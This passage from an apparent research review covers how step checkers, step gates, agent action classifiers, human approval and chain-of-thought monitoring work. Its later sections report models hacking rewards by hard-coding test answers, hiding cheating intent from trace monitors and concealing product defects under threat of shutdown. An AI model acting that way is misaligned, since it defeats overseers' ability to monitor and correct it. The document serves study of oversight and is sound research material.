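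The measure can also show the effect of a hint. On 100 questions about whether someone had behaved badly, 58% of the model's ordinary responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested an answer, only 15% did, and the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time. In most of the responses to prompts with a hint, no reasoning step made a measurable difference, even if it mentioned the hint.

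Du and colleagues then asked other Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to read the text and rate how important each step was. Because the importance labels are estimates, the researchers calculated the highest score a model could be expected to get. The best model scored about a ninth of that.

Training helped mostly on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In these responses, 55% to 60% of the steps that the trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, which is close to the best possible. In responses that ended correctly, only 8% to 16% were, although about 72% was possible. The better result on wrong answers may somewhat overstate the judges' ability, because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

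This test of the judges covered only maths problems and traces from small models. Larger judges might do better, but there is reason to expect difficulty at any size, because a step's importance, unlike its validity, which depends on the text, depends on what the model would otherwise have done.

Suppose two models write Solution B word for word. One has seen the puzzle before and would answer 1/3 from any starting point, so none of its steps is important. The other would usually miscount, but avoided the error this time because it wrote in step 3 that Bob has two red balls. A checker that reads only the text must give both solutions the same scores, and it would be correct to mark every step valid.

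This measure can give a step zero importance even when the final answer depends on it. For example, a strong model may work out one part of a long logical expression correctly every time. Writing down that result doesn't change the model's chance of success, but a wrong result there might have led to a wrong answer. Testing whether the model used a step requires changing the step.

### Reading the computation behind a step

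If the text doesn't contain enough information, a checker could look inside the model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built one at Meta for Llama 3.1 8B. It works in four stages:

1. The researchers replace a block in each layer of the model with a transcoder, a component that approximates what the block does using a small number of active features. Researchers can often interpret a feature, for example as standing for multiplication.
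2. For each step, software traces which tokens and features contributed to the model's output and how they influenced one another. The result is called an attribution graph.
3. Software summarises the graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected.
4. A small classifier uses those numbers to predict whether the step is correct.

One measure of such a classifier is how often it ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. On arithmetic, the graph checker scored 92.5% and the best alternative 76.5%. On grade-school word problems, the figures were 70.2% and 62.6%. The alternatives used the model's output probabilities or simpler readings of its internal states. The main comparison didn't include a process reward model, so it doesn't show that the graph is more useful than the text.

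The checker is also not accurate enough to rely on. To catch 95% of the wrong steps in word problems, it would have to flag about 80% of the correct ones. It transfers badly between tasks, and when trained on arithmetic it scored 57.0% on word problems, below the best alternative. Training on all three of the study's tasks (arithmetic, word problems and true-or-false logic) brought this back up to 70.6%.

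The graph's main advantage is that it can show why a step went wrong. When asked to work out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied by 7 too early. The checker flagged that step, and the researchers traced the error to a feature associated with multiplication. When they switched the feature off and ran the step again, the model added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

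This is direct evidence of what caused a step, which no text-based score can give. It comes from a single example, though the researchers also fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. The classifier learned only to separate correct steps from incorrect ones, so it could still pass a valid step that had nothing to do with the model's answer. The graph also describes the model as altered with transcoders, and this version only approximates the original. Zhao and colleagues think the method needs too much computation for routine checking and present it as a research tool.

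## Holding the next step until the last one passes

A step checker's score has no effect on the model's reasoning unless something acts on it. A step gate uses the score to hold the model's next step until the last one has passed. In Ought's placebo program, a gate with a checker good enough to catch the mistaken "Yes" about the azithromycin participants would have paused the run there, before that answer led to "Unclear".

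The procedure has five parts:

1. **Propose.** The model reads the question and the accepted steps, then writes one new step.
2. **Check.** The step checker judges it.
3. **Accept.** If the step passes, software adds it to the accepted steps and asks for another, or ends the run if the step states the answer.
4. **Revise.** If the step fails, software removes it and the model tries again, with or without an explanation of what was wrong.
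5. **Hand over.** If the model runs out of retries, or the step is of a kind that always needs approval, the run pauses for a person.

LogicTrack works this way, with a logic solver as part of its checker, but it accepts the best failed attempt instead of handing over. A gate also needs a limit on the total number of steps, because a model can write valid steps indefinitely without getting closer to an answer. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of checking every step, certifies only that each step is valid, not that it makes progress.

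### Telling the model what was wrong

*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) requires each reasoning step to pass a check before the next one is taken, on questions that require facts from several passages. The model receives ten passages, some of them irrelevant, and each step may state only one fact or draw one inference. A separate 8-billion-parameter model reads the question, the passages and the steps so far, then returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any error and guidance for the next attempt.

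One question asks whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The model wrote that Lake Eden is in New York, which it took from a passage about a place there called Eden. When the model had to check its own step, it approved it. SAFE's checker responded:

- **Verdict:** the step contradicts the passages.
- **Diagnosis:** another passage puts Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada.
- **Guidance:** correct the step to say that Lake Eden is in Alberta.

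Kwon and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The models wrote one step at a time in every version, so the comparison isolates the effect of checking:

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80.8% | 85.5% | 63.9% | 76.7% |
| Model checks its own steps | 78.6% | 83.7% | 63.3% | 75.2% |
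| SAFE | 90.8% | 90.3% | 75.6% | 85.6% |

Stronger models gained less. On 300 questions, SAFE raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%.

Some of the improvement may come from the checker doing the reasoning itself. In the Lake Eden example, its guidance contains the corrected fact. Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.6% without checking, 77.9% with only diagnoses, and 85.4% with only guidance. SAFE raised the scores of all five models from between 66% and 81% to between 84% and 87%. Kwon and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains come from stepwise checking and not from any particular model. But the scores would also converge if the checker were supplying many of the missing facts, and it had trained on questions from the same three benchmarks.

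An inspector who sees only the accepted step "Lake Eden is in Alberta" can't tell that the model first gave a different step and changed it on instruction. The record also needs to include the rejected attempts and the guidance.

### Twenty steps with a gate

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one wrong 2% of the time. The chance that it gets all 20 right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

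With a checker that catches 80% of bad steps and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, each attempt has a 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 chance of producing a good step that passes and a 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 chance of producing a bad step that passes. So 93.5% of attempts pass, and 0.931/0.935, or about 99.6%, of the accepted steps are good. Over 20 steps, this raises the share of error-free chains to about 92%. Each step takes 1/0.935, or about 1.07, attempts on average, so the whole chain takes between 21 and 22.

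A fairly weak checker therefore removes about three-quarters of the failures with little extra work. Because good steps far outnumber bad ones, three-quarters of its rejections are false alarms. These hardly matter when software automatically asks for another attempt, but they would be a serious problem if a person had to review every rejection.

The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that each retry has the same 2% chance of error as the first attempt. The second assumption often fails for models. In Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles, for instance, a model got a few positions wrong more than half the time.

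Take the extreme case, in which the model makes the same mistake every time at 2% of steps and never errs elsewhere. The table assumes up to three retries, and that any good step the checker wrongly stops will pass on a later attempt:

| | Finishes without error | Finishes with an error | Stops for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Fresh attempt on each retry | 92% | 8% | almost 0% |
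| Same error, and the checker repeats its verdict | 67% | 6% | 28% |
| Same error, and the checker judges afresh each time | 67% | 18% | 15% |

When retries repeat the same error, the gate doesn't produce more correct chains and helps only by stopping some of the wrong ones. Retries can do harm if the checker's verdict on the same step varies, because each retry gives a bad step another chance to pass. A bad step with a 20% chance of passing each check has a 59% chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

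Feedback is one way to make a retry differ from the previous attempt. SAFE ran its models at temperature 0, which always selects the most probable token, so a retry without feedback would have reproduced the same step. Kwon and colleagues still saw models repeat mistakes after receiving an accurate diagnosis and explicit guidance.

### Step size, threshold and retries

Small steps are easier to judge but need more calls to the checker, and large steps can hide a missing link. In another of SAFE's examples, the question was which of two films had the director who died earlier. The model began with Chester Withey's date of death, without first establishing that he had directed one of the films. It missed this gap when checking its own work and eventually answered with the director's name instead of the film's title. SAFE's checker rejected the opening step and prompted the model to supply the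 missing link.

A designer who can't define a step by its content can set limits on its length. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses steps of 10 to 2,048 tokens and allows at most 50 steps per answer. When a step reaches 2,048 tokens, a checker has to judge more than a thousand words at once.

The threshold sets the level of checker confidence required for a step to pass. Suppose a stricter setting in the 20-step example catches 95% of bad steps but stops 30% of good ones. With fresh retries, about 97% of chains are free of error, and the average step takes 1.46 attempts instead of 1.07. The stricter setting therefore produces five more correct chains in a hundred for about a third more work, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious an error would be.

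Kwon and colleagues tried retry limits from one to five. Limits above three brought only marginal gains and sometimes slightly lowered accuracy. They settled on limits of three retries and ten steps, which took fewer than 15 model calls per question on average. When the model checked itself, raising the retry limit added many more calls but little improvement.

Some steps need more scrutiny than others. In SAFE, 59% of the errors the checker detected were in the first three steps, where a mistake can affect everything after it. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) treats calls to the checker as a limited resource. It first applies fixed rules that need little compute, and discards steps that break an explicit constraint without calling the checker on them.

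### Gating only actions that are hard to undo

An AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line, can do damage that deleting a reasoning step would not undo. Many developers therefore let the agent reason freely and require a check before it takes a consequential action.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a gate for the company's coding agent. The agent never needs a check to read or search files. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because programmers can review and reverse those edits through version control. A classifier checks most other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, before they run.

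The classifier starts with a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. The model reasons about an action at length only if the filter flags it. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in ordinary use and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the slower review cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous ones missed to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

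After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to proceed. Control passes to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

This gate's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The gate deliberately withholds the agent's reasoning and explanations, which might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't. The verdict therefore doesn't show why the agent chose an action. Anthropic treats reading the agent's reasoning trace as a separate, complementary safeguard, since a model whose trace doesn't reveal its motives may still attempt an action that the classifier blocks.

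### Reducing the wait

A gate adds delay at every step, because the model can't continue until the checker has finished. In SAFE, some of that delay comes from the model and checker both rereading the same passages each time. Kwon and colleagues avoided 89% of the computation spent on reading input by storing the results of processing those passages.

Having a small, fast model write most of the steps gives a larger saving. In step-level speculative reasoning, a small draft model proposes a whole step, and a judge accepts it or has a larger, stronger model write the step instead. *Vanguard* (2026) has the draft model offer several candidates, and the judge picks one or rejects them all. This works like a step gate, except that the larger model replaces rejected steps and is less likely to repeat the error.

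The threshold can determine whether this saves any time. In *ConfSpec*, Liu and He (2026) tested SpecReason, an earlier method in which the large model scores each drafted step. Across five benchmarks, the large model working alone averaged 82.0% accuracy. With a threshold of 7, SpecReason ran 1.72 times as fast, but accuracy fell to 64.8%. Raising the threshold to 9 brought accuracy back up to 76.5% but made SpecReason slightly slower than the large model alone.

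In Liu and He's method, the draft model writes several steps ahead, and the large model writes its version of each one in parallel. The draft model then judges whether the two versions mean the same thing, and the large model decides if the draft model is not confident. One small model's judgments matched the large model's only 56% of the time overall, but 81% when it was at least 90% confident. The method ran up to 2.24 times as fast as the large model with similar accuracy. However, it checks for agreement with the large model, so a mistake that both models make will pass.

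*From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) presents SpecGuard, a system that scores each drafted step without a separate judge. It uses two signals from inside the model: the probability of the step's least likely token, and how strongly the step's tokens attend to the question and the accepted steps. SpecGuard improved accuracy by up to 3.6% and cut delay by about 11% compared with earlier methods. The attention score roughly indicates what a step draws on, but a model can attend to a passage and still misread it.

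Another approach, used in *DREAM-R* (2026), is to overlap the work. The large model reasons while the draft model writes and the checker evaluates the draft. If the draft passes, the large model discards its own version. Some reasoning therefore goes ahead before the check finishes. Software can discard unwanted text, but the same shortcut would be unsafe for making a payment or deleting a file.

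### When to ask a person

People are far slower than any checker model, so a designer has to use their attention sparingly. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat this as a scheduling problem. Checking after every step wastes time when the agent is doing well, but if the user checks only at the end and something went wrong, they have to search the whole run for the first error and the agent has to redo everything after it.

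Their model uses the agent's chance of success at each step and the time needed to check, find an error and redo work. It works backwards from the last step to find the checking schedule with the lowest expected time. In one example, an agent has five steps with success rates of 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each check, search and redo takes the same amount of time. Once step 1 has passed, the best schedule checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

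In an experiment with 48 people supervising simulated agents, scheduled checks reduced task completion time by 13.5% compared with one check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model assumes a person who looks at a wrong result will recognise it. But in an earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, even though checking was their main job.

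### Do people catch the errors?

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a trip. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could correct each action as it came up, some could do both, and some could do neither.

Most participants trusted the plans, sound or not. On the three tasks with flawed plans, their trust matched the plan's quality only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and the group. Letting people edit the plans improved one flawed plan but lowered the average score of all three good plans from a perfect 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8.

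On one task, the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people control individual actions significantly raised the success rate, from 3–6% to 22–23%, but more than three-quarters of those people still ended up with the wrong result.

A record of the agent's steps can be misleading. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that shows its steps and asks for approval before irreversible actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three participants noticed.

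In the next study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable. A final design based on the list helped people find errors faster but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. These studies are small, but they suggest that a sensible sequence of steps can reassure a reviewer who hasn't checked whether the agent carried them out correctly.

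### Attention declines with repetition

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest test of approvals. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the automated classifier blocked 89%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

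The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Its usage data support the same conclusion, though. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People do seem to object when a request is infrequent and about something they care about, although most permission prompts are harmless, which may also explain part of the difference.

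Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for the same decline over months. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Between the earlier and later parts of each reviewer's record, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' first and most recent reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and the agents' code may have improved enough to justify more approvals.

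Prompts can also fail because they don't show people what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource that every prompt uses up, including prompts about harmless actions. A reviewer can read every request when there are five a day, but when there are 500 will probably approve a dangerous one near the end. The paper supports this with modelling, not with a study of reviewers. In the 20-step example, this is a reason to let software handle the first few rejections, since most of them are false alarms.

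*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and watching for warning signs, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Planting errors, as Anthropic did, tests reviewers more directly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that are wrong in ways that matter and having software block each one before it takes effect. If reviewers approve these as a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the company's policy describes.

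## Training with step feedback without spoiling the record

A step gate corrects one answer at a time. Developers can also train the model on a step checker's scores so that it writes better steps to begin with. But if the checker gives higher scores to tidy derivations or innocent-sounding intentions, the model learns to write those, and its trace can become a worse guide to how it reached the answer.

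### Step scores as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a problem, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group of attempts at that problem. In mathematics, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called outcome supervision.

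When every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the reward. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 85% of the time. In *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and still earned none on 39.9% after a full pass of training. GRPO also gives every token in a correct attempt the same credit, including those in a bad step that didn't make the answer wrong.

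Step scores could fill both gaps. The simplest way to use them is to reward their product instead of the final answer. When Agrawal and colleagues tried this on hard problems, the scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The checker used in training gave the resulting solutions an average score of 0.51, but a second checker not used in training gave them 0.03.

VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed. (This is a gate on the training signal, not a step gate.) Each step then gets credit for its own score and the scores of all the steps after it:

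*c*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ + *r*ⱼ₊₁ + … + *r*ₛ

Three steps scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would get credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1, because each step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Software then subtracts the average credit for all attempts at the problem and divides by the standard deviation, so a habit that raises every credit by the same amount doesn't change the results.

These are the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

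| Reward used in training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Final answer only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Final answer only, with a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Step scores multiplied together | 10.0% |
| The same, but only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credits on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Limiting when the step scores apply mattered more than how the method combined them. The improvement over ordinary GRPO is 3.0 percentage points, and 1.6 points for a model with 7 billion parameters. Agrawal and colleagues report gains of about 20% and 12%, which are averages of the relative gains on each benchmark. More than two-thirds of the smaller model's improvement came from a single benchmark.

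Subtracting the average doesn't help when a habit raises some attempts' credits more than others'. For example, if all step scores are positive, an attempt can get more credit by having more steps.

### Rules in place of a trained scorer

A model can learn to exploit a trained scorer's quirks, but in some fields fixed rules can do the scoring instead. *Beyond Outcome Verification* (Pronesti, Belz and Hou, 2026) studies risk-of-bias assessment, in which medical reviewers judge whether the way researchers ran a trial could have distorted its results. Published guidelines set out the criteria and how individual judgements lead to an overall rating, so software can check the intermediate steps by rule.

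Models trained with these checks had F1 scores up to 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for the final rating. F1 combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. The intermediate decisions of the models trained with checks also fitted their final ratings much better.

That makes the record more consistent, which helps a reviewer find the judgement behind a rating. But the model could still settle on a rating first and then fill in the decisions that lead to it.

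### Correct but empty steps

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small models to answer questions about a passage. They call a step "faithful" if the passage supports it, which is closer to validity.

Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave supported answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were supported in every sentence. Rewarding the model only for correct answers made its answers better supported but its traces worse. A trace containing an invented fact still earned full reward if the answer was correct.

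The FaithRL method penalises every token if the answer is wrong. If the answer is right, another model checks each sentence of the trace against the passage and gives it +1 or −1. FaithRL also cuts some traces at the first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new ending from there, so that training can compare two endings to the same beginning. Without these new endings, the share of supported answers across five benchmarks fell from 79.8% to 67.2%.

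The sentence reward had a side effect. Models began to write steps that were correct but added nothing, because each one still earned a point. Nie and colleagues responded with a penalty for repetition:

1. For each sentence, software finds the most similar earlier sentence in the trace.
2. If the similarity is above 0.9 and the passage supports the new sentence, the software counts it as a repeat.
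3. The reward drops by 0.2 for each time the model has returned to that earlier sentence. The first repeat earns 0.8, and the fifth earns nothing.

With all components in place, the model's average accuracy score was 62.3, compared with 54.2 for the best earlier method and 38.7 for rewarding only the answers. The penalty for empty steps contributed only about one point. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in traces that reached a correct answer fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

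The penalty applies to repetition but not irrelevance. In a trace about the azithromycin placebo, a sentence about the history of trachoma control would get full reward if it was accurate and the model hadn't already written it. Neither the reward nor the penalty depends on whether the sentence affected the answer.

### How much step labels add

Step labels from people are expensive, so it matters how much they add. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

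The proof works by reconstructing the missing labels. Suppose a data set gives the total reward for each attempt but not the reward for each step. A learner can search for the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, and then train as if those were the real ones. The resulting error in the estimated value of any strategy is at most proportional to

*H*³ᐟ² · √(*C* · log(*M*/δ) / *N*)

where *H* is the number of steps, *N* the number of attempts in the data, *M* the number of candidate reward rules and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. *C* measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the strategy takes a given step in a given situation and how often the data contains it.

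The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The total reward is the sum of step rewards, each of which depends only on the current situation and the step taken.
- The true reward rule is among the candidates.
- The data covers, step by step, whatever the trained model may go on to do.

The advance is in the third assumption, which requires the data to cover only individual steps. Earlier reasoning suggested that the data had to cover whole sequences of steps, and the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with length. Covering individual steps is much easier, but it is still a strong assumption for a language model, because the model can learn to write steps that its old data rarely contains.

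A polynomial difference can also be large in practice. To keep the error bound constant, *N* has to grow with the cube of *H*, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many attempts.

Jia and colleagues also examined step labels that estimate the chance of success after a step by completing the solution repeatedly from there. They proved that using this chance as a reward can lead to a worse strategy. The change in the chance (the advantage) is a safe reward whichever model does the completing. With this reward, a step that leaves a 75% chance unchanged earns nothing, even though success is likely.

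Guo (2026) argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that step labels are worth using to train a checker if different models can reach the same answers through different steps. A developer can test this by training two models from different random starting points and comparing their intermediate steps. If the condition holds, Guo claims, a checker for solutions of *n* steps needs about *n*/ln *n* times as many examples with final-answer labels alone as with step labels. For 20 steps, that is about 6.7 times.

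The printed proof doesn't support this ratio. Its error bounds for the two kinds of label differ only inside a logarithm, so both kinds would need nearly the same number of examples. Guo's measurement is better evidence. On MATH problems with solutions averaging about 14 steps, the checker needed 4.8 times as many examples without step labels as with them.

The two results don't conflict, because they concern different tasks. Step labels can greatly reduce the data needed to train a checker, even if a model can learn to solve problems from outcomes alone. But both results are about the number of examples needed to reach a given level of performance, and a model can perform well even when its trace is misleading.

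### Penalising what the trace reveals

In 2025 OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks where it could cheat, and it often stated its intention to cheat in its reasoning trace. When the researchers penalised traces that a monitor flagged, the model learned to leave that intention out of the trace and kept cheating.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues saw the same pattern in a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). Each programming task came with two visible tests and a third that the model couldn't see. Passing the visible tests earned full reward, so the model could cheat by writing their expected answers into its code. A monitor read the trace and added a reward when it found no sign of cheating. The model cheated less for about 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and returned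 to cheating.

On two other tasks, traces became misleading even though training used no monitor. One was a set of hard maths problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number. The model wrote what looked like real working, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) also attributes a loss of monitorability to badly specified rewards.

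The misleading traces were easy to read, so a developer who checked only for garbled text would not have noticed that they were misleading. A language model rated the legibility of the final traces at 3.9 or more out of 4 under every reward.

These experiments were designed to make cheating likely. Anwar and colleagues first trained the programming model on a few examples of cheating, and the maths prompt contained a hint about the flaw. The results show how the damage can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

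### Traces graded by accident

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had rewarded traces by mistake while training several released models. Some graders (language models that score a model's attempts) could read the traces as well as the outputs. OpenAI found the problem by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which exposed traces in 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

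OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much harm. Access to the trace had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and a standard measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company also deliberately graded traces in experiments, nearly all of which had more affected samples than any of the released models. The trace properties it measured didn't change substantially.

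OpenAI shared a draft with outside reviewers. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the draft and estimates that it removes about 80% of the concern that news of the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about any effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered its score only in those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish without any change in its monitorability score. Redwood puts the chance of this kind of outcome at perhaps 3%. But training runs at leading companies are so large that even a tiny affected share could involve more training than most published experiments. OpenAI hasn't published the size of the run, so outsiders can't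 work out how much pressure the model was under.

In that scenario the trace would probably still reveal it if the model attempted something harmful, but developers would lose early evidence that the model had harmful goals. Redwood also warns against focusing on this one mistake, since traces can deteriorate in other ways, such as when a company trains a new model on an older one's outputs.

### Leaving the trace unrewarded

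One approach is never to reward or punish the trace. OpenAI describes a reasoning model's trace as a private space where the model learns that it can think anything without punishment. When a presentable trace doesn't affect the reward, training puts less pressure on the model to write one.

The drawback of this policy is that it rules out the step rewards described above. A developer can't train on step scores and also keep the same text free of training pressure.

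Supervising only outputs also gives incomplete protection. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the CoT* reports that training against a monitor that sees only outputs can still make traces misleading. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start writing safe-looking traces too. And because the output depends on the text before it, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Countermeasures improved monitorability in two of three settings without hurting task performance.

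Sometimes outcome rewards have the opposite effect. According to *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain-of-Thought*, earlier studies of whether reinforcement learning damages monitorability gave inconsistent results. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, examined reports that monitorability improves early in training that rewards only correct answers. They found that the improvement depends heavily on the training data, especially its variety and whether it includes instruction-following tasks. They also found that better reasoning performance didn't imply a more transparent trace.

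Xiong and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the model's responses becoming less varied and to the model paying more attention to the prompt. They don't attribute it to the answer depending more on the trace. A monitor can therefore get better at predicting a model even if the model's answers depend no more on its written steps than before.

### Rewarding only foreseeable approval

In 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed another approach, MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). It rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. Actual later outcomes don't affect the reward.

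Suppose a system selects passages about a trial and then judges whether the trial used a placebo. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards the selecting step when the final answer is right, so that step could learn to signal the answer through its choice of passages. Training Selection-Inference's components together carries this risk. Under MONA, an overseer looks at the selected passages and judges whether they would help someone answer the question. A secret signal gets no reward because the overseer can't see how it would help.

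VeriGate does the reverse, giving an early step credit for the scores of later ones. This helps when a step's value becomes clear only afterwards, but it also rewards any early step that leads to high scores later, whether or not a person could understand why it worked.

A model trained with MONA misses strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't foresee, so its results depend on the overseer's judgement. MONA also doesn't stop a model from learning to please the overseer within a single step. Shorter steps leave less room for this but require the overseer to judge more often.

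### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Anwar and colleagues propose rewarding the trace for being informative, without using a checker. They measure this by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a trace carries no information about some property of the output beyond what the question already gives, no monitor can use it to predict that property. If it carries an amount *I* of such information, reading it can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most √(2*I*).

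A developer often doesn't know in advance which property will matter, so the reward uses the output as a whole. The model makes several attempts at a question, and software calculates how probable each output is after its own trace and after the traces from the other attempts:

reward = [log *p*(output, given its own trace) − log(average *p*(output) over all the traces)] / output length

Suppose the output is the single token "Yes", with a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.5 on average over all traces. The reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the reward is zero because it makes no difference which trace the model wrote. A question the model always answers the same way therefore provides almost no training signal.

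A trace can give more information about the output without giving more about the property that matters. For example, a reader could learn from the trace how a program names its variables but not whether the program cheats.

The follow-up *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses this reward in a separate training stage, with no reward for correct answers. Two changes make it safer. A cap on the reward concentrates training on the least informative traces, and a penalty for changing which outputs follow a given trace discourages the model from giving words private meanings.

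One test started with a model that had learned to hide its cheating on programming tasks. To check whether longer traces alone would help, the researchers also trained a version that earned a reward for length:

| | Before | After training for informative traces | After training for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
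| Cheating that a monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Honest solutions wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating. Most of the improvement came from what Anwar and colleagues call "replacement", in which the model switches to traces that had always led it to correct code, and not from "revelation", in which its traces disclose the old behaviour.

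In another test, training on invented documents had taught a customer-support model to conceal product defects. Further documents then told it that a monitor read its traces and that it would be shut down if the monitor found signs of concealment. The model kept denying defects but made its strategy harder to see in the trace. Training for informative traces cut its false denials from 55.6% to 24.5%, and a monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained, up from 39.5% before the training. In a third test, the researchers had trained a model to write shorter traces, which made them less complete. On science questions, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, but on competition maths it recovered only 24%.

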